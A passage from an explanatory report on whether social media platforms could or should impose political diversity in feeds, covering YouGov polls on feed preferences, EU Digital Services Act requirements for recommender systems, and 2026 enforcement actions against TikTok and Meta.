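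Polls suggest that many people would prefer less curation. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (August 2026), a report on YouGov's findings, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It is just as possible that people who like algorithmic feeds use social media more for that reason.

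Another YouGov poll included an option closer to a diversity policy. Only 4% of Americans wanted an editorial team or appointed user to select the posts they see, compared with 51% for chronological order and 24% for an algorithm. Adults under 30 preferred the algorithm, by 51% to 30%. Neither result shows how many people would accept one inserted post in fifty, which is much less intrusive than having an editor choose the whole feed. People may also act differently from what they tell pollsters. Most participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were using X's algorithmic feed, although anyone could switch to the chronological one.

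Asking for consent would answer much of the objection but would probably reduce the benefit. In Levy's experiment, most conservatives who were offered liberal outlets refused them all, and they may have been the people with the most to gain. A platform could instead turn the diverse feed on by default and let people switch it off. More people would have it, including many who never made a decision. This would be a reasonable compromise if the platform announced the change clearly and made the off switch easy to find.

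Applying a diversity rule to only some users might still help. When Pisani and colleagues gave the chronological feed to a random 10% of users, segregation fell in 86% of simulations. But volunteers wouldn't be a random sample, and they might already follow a more varied set of accounts than other users.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms rank content but does not require political diversity. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess someone's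 interests or behaviour.

Articles 34 and 35 require the same large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The act lists adapting a recommender system as one possible measure, but it sets no quota for opposing views and no target for the political mix of a feed.

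The option without profiling won't necessarily make a feed more diverse. A chronological list of posts from followed accounts would qualify, but it would be one-sided for anyone who mostly follows their own side, as the French Twitter users did. A list of the most popular posts in the country would also qualify and would probably be more mixed.

The act would still affect how a platform could introduce a diversity rule. If inserted posts played a significant part in the feed, the platform would have to disclose this. Choosing posts according to a user's politics is a form of profiling, so the platform would also have to let users switch to a version without it. EU data protection law restricts processing data that reveal political opinions, so a platform would probably need explicit consent to infer which party each user supports. A compulsory, personalized diversity rule is therefore hard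 to reconcile with European law. Showing everyone the same political mix would avoid the profiling, but many users would find the feed less interesting.

A regulator could try to base a diversity requirement on the duty to protect civic discourse. It would have to show that one-sided feeds are a systemic risk and that inserting opposing posts is an effective remedy. The second would be especially hard to show because the best experiments find effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

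Enforcement has so far concentrated on other harms. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's algorithm draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The alleged breaches are of Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

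In 2023, Bengani and colleagues quoted TikTok as saying that it avoided recommending a series of similar posts about subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness. The Commission now considers TikTok's safeguards inadequate. The company calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Whichever side is right, a platform's promise to diversify its feed is of little use unless outsiders can check the results.

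The case could still take a long time. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this is the fifth preliminary finding against the company, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences. Meta faces similar complaints. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission objected to addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, including personalized recommendations. The latest step came on 3 December and concerns scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

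Lawmakers and regulators have mostly tried to give users more control. Australia's Parliament passed a law on 25 November 2026 that will let people opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' stated preferences. This change may well protect a teenager who keeps getting videos about weight loss. For political content, it could have the opposite effect to a diversity rule, because when Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds by what users said they wanted, the feeds became more one-sided.
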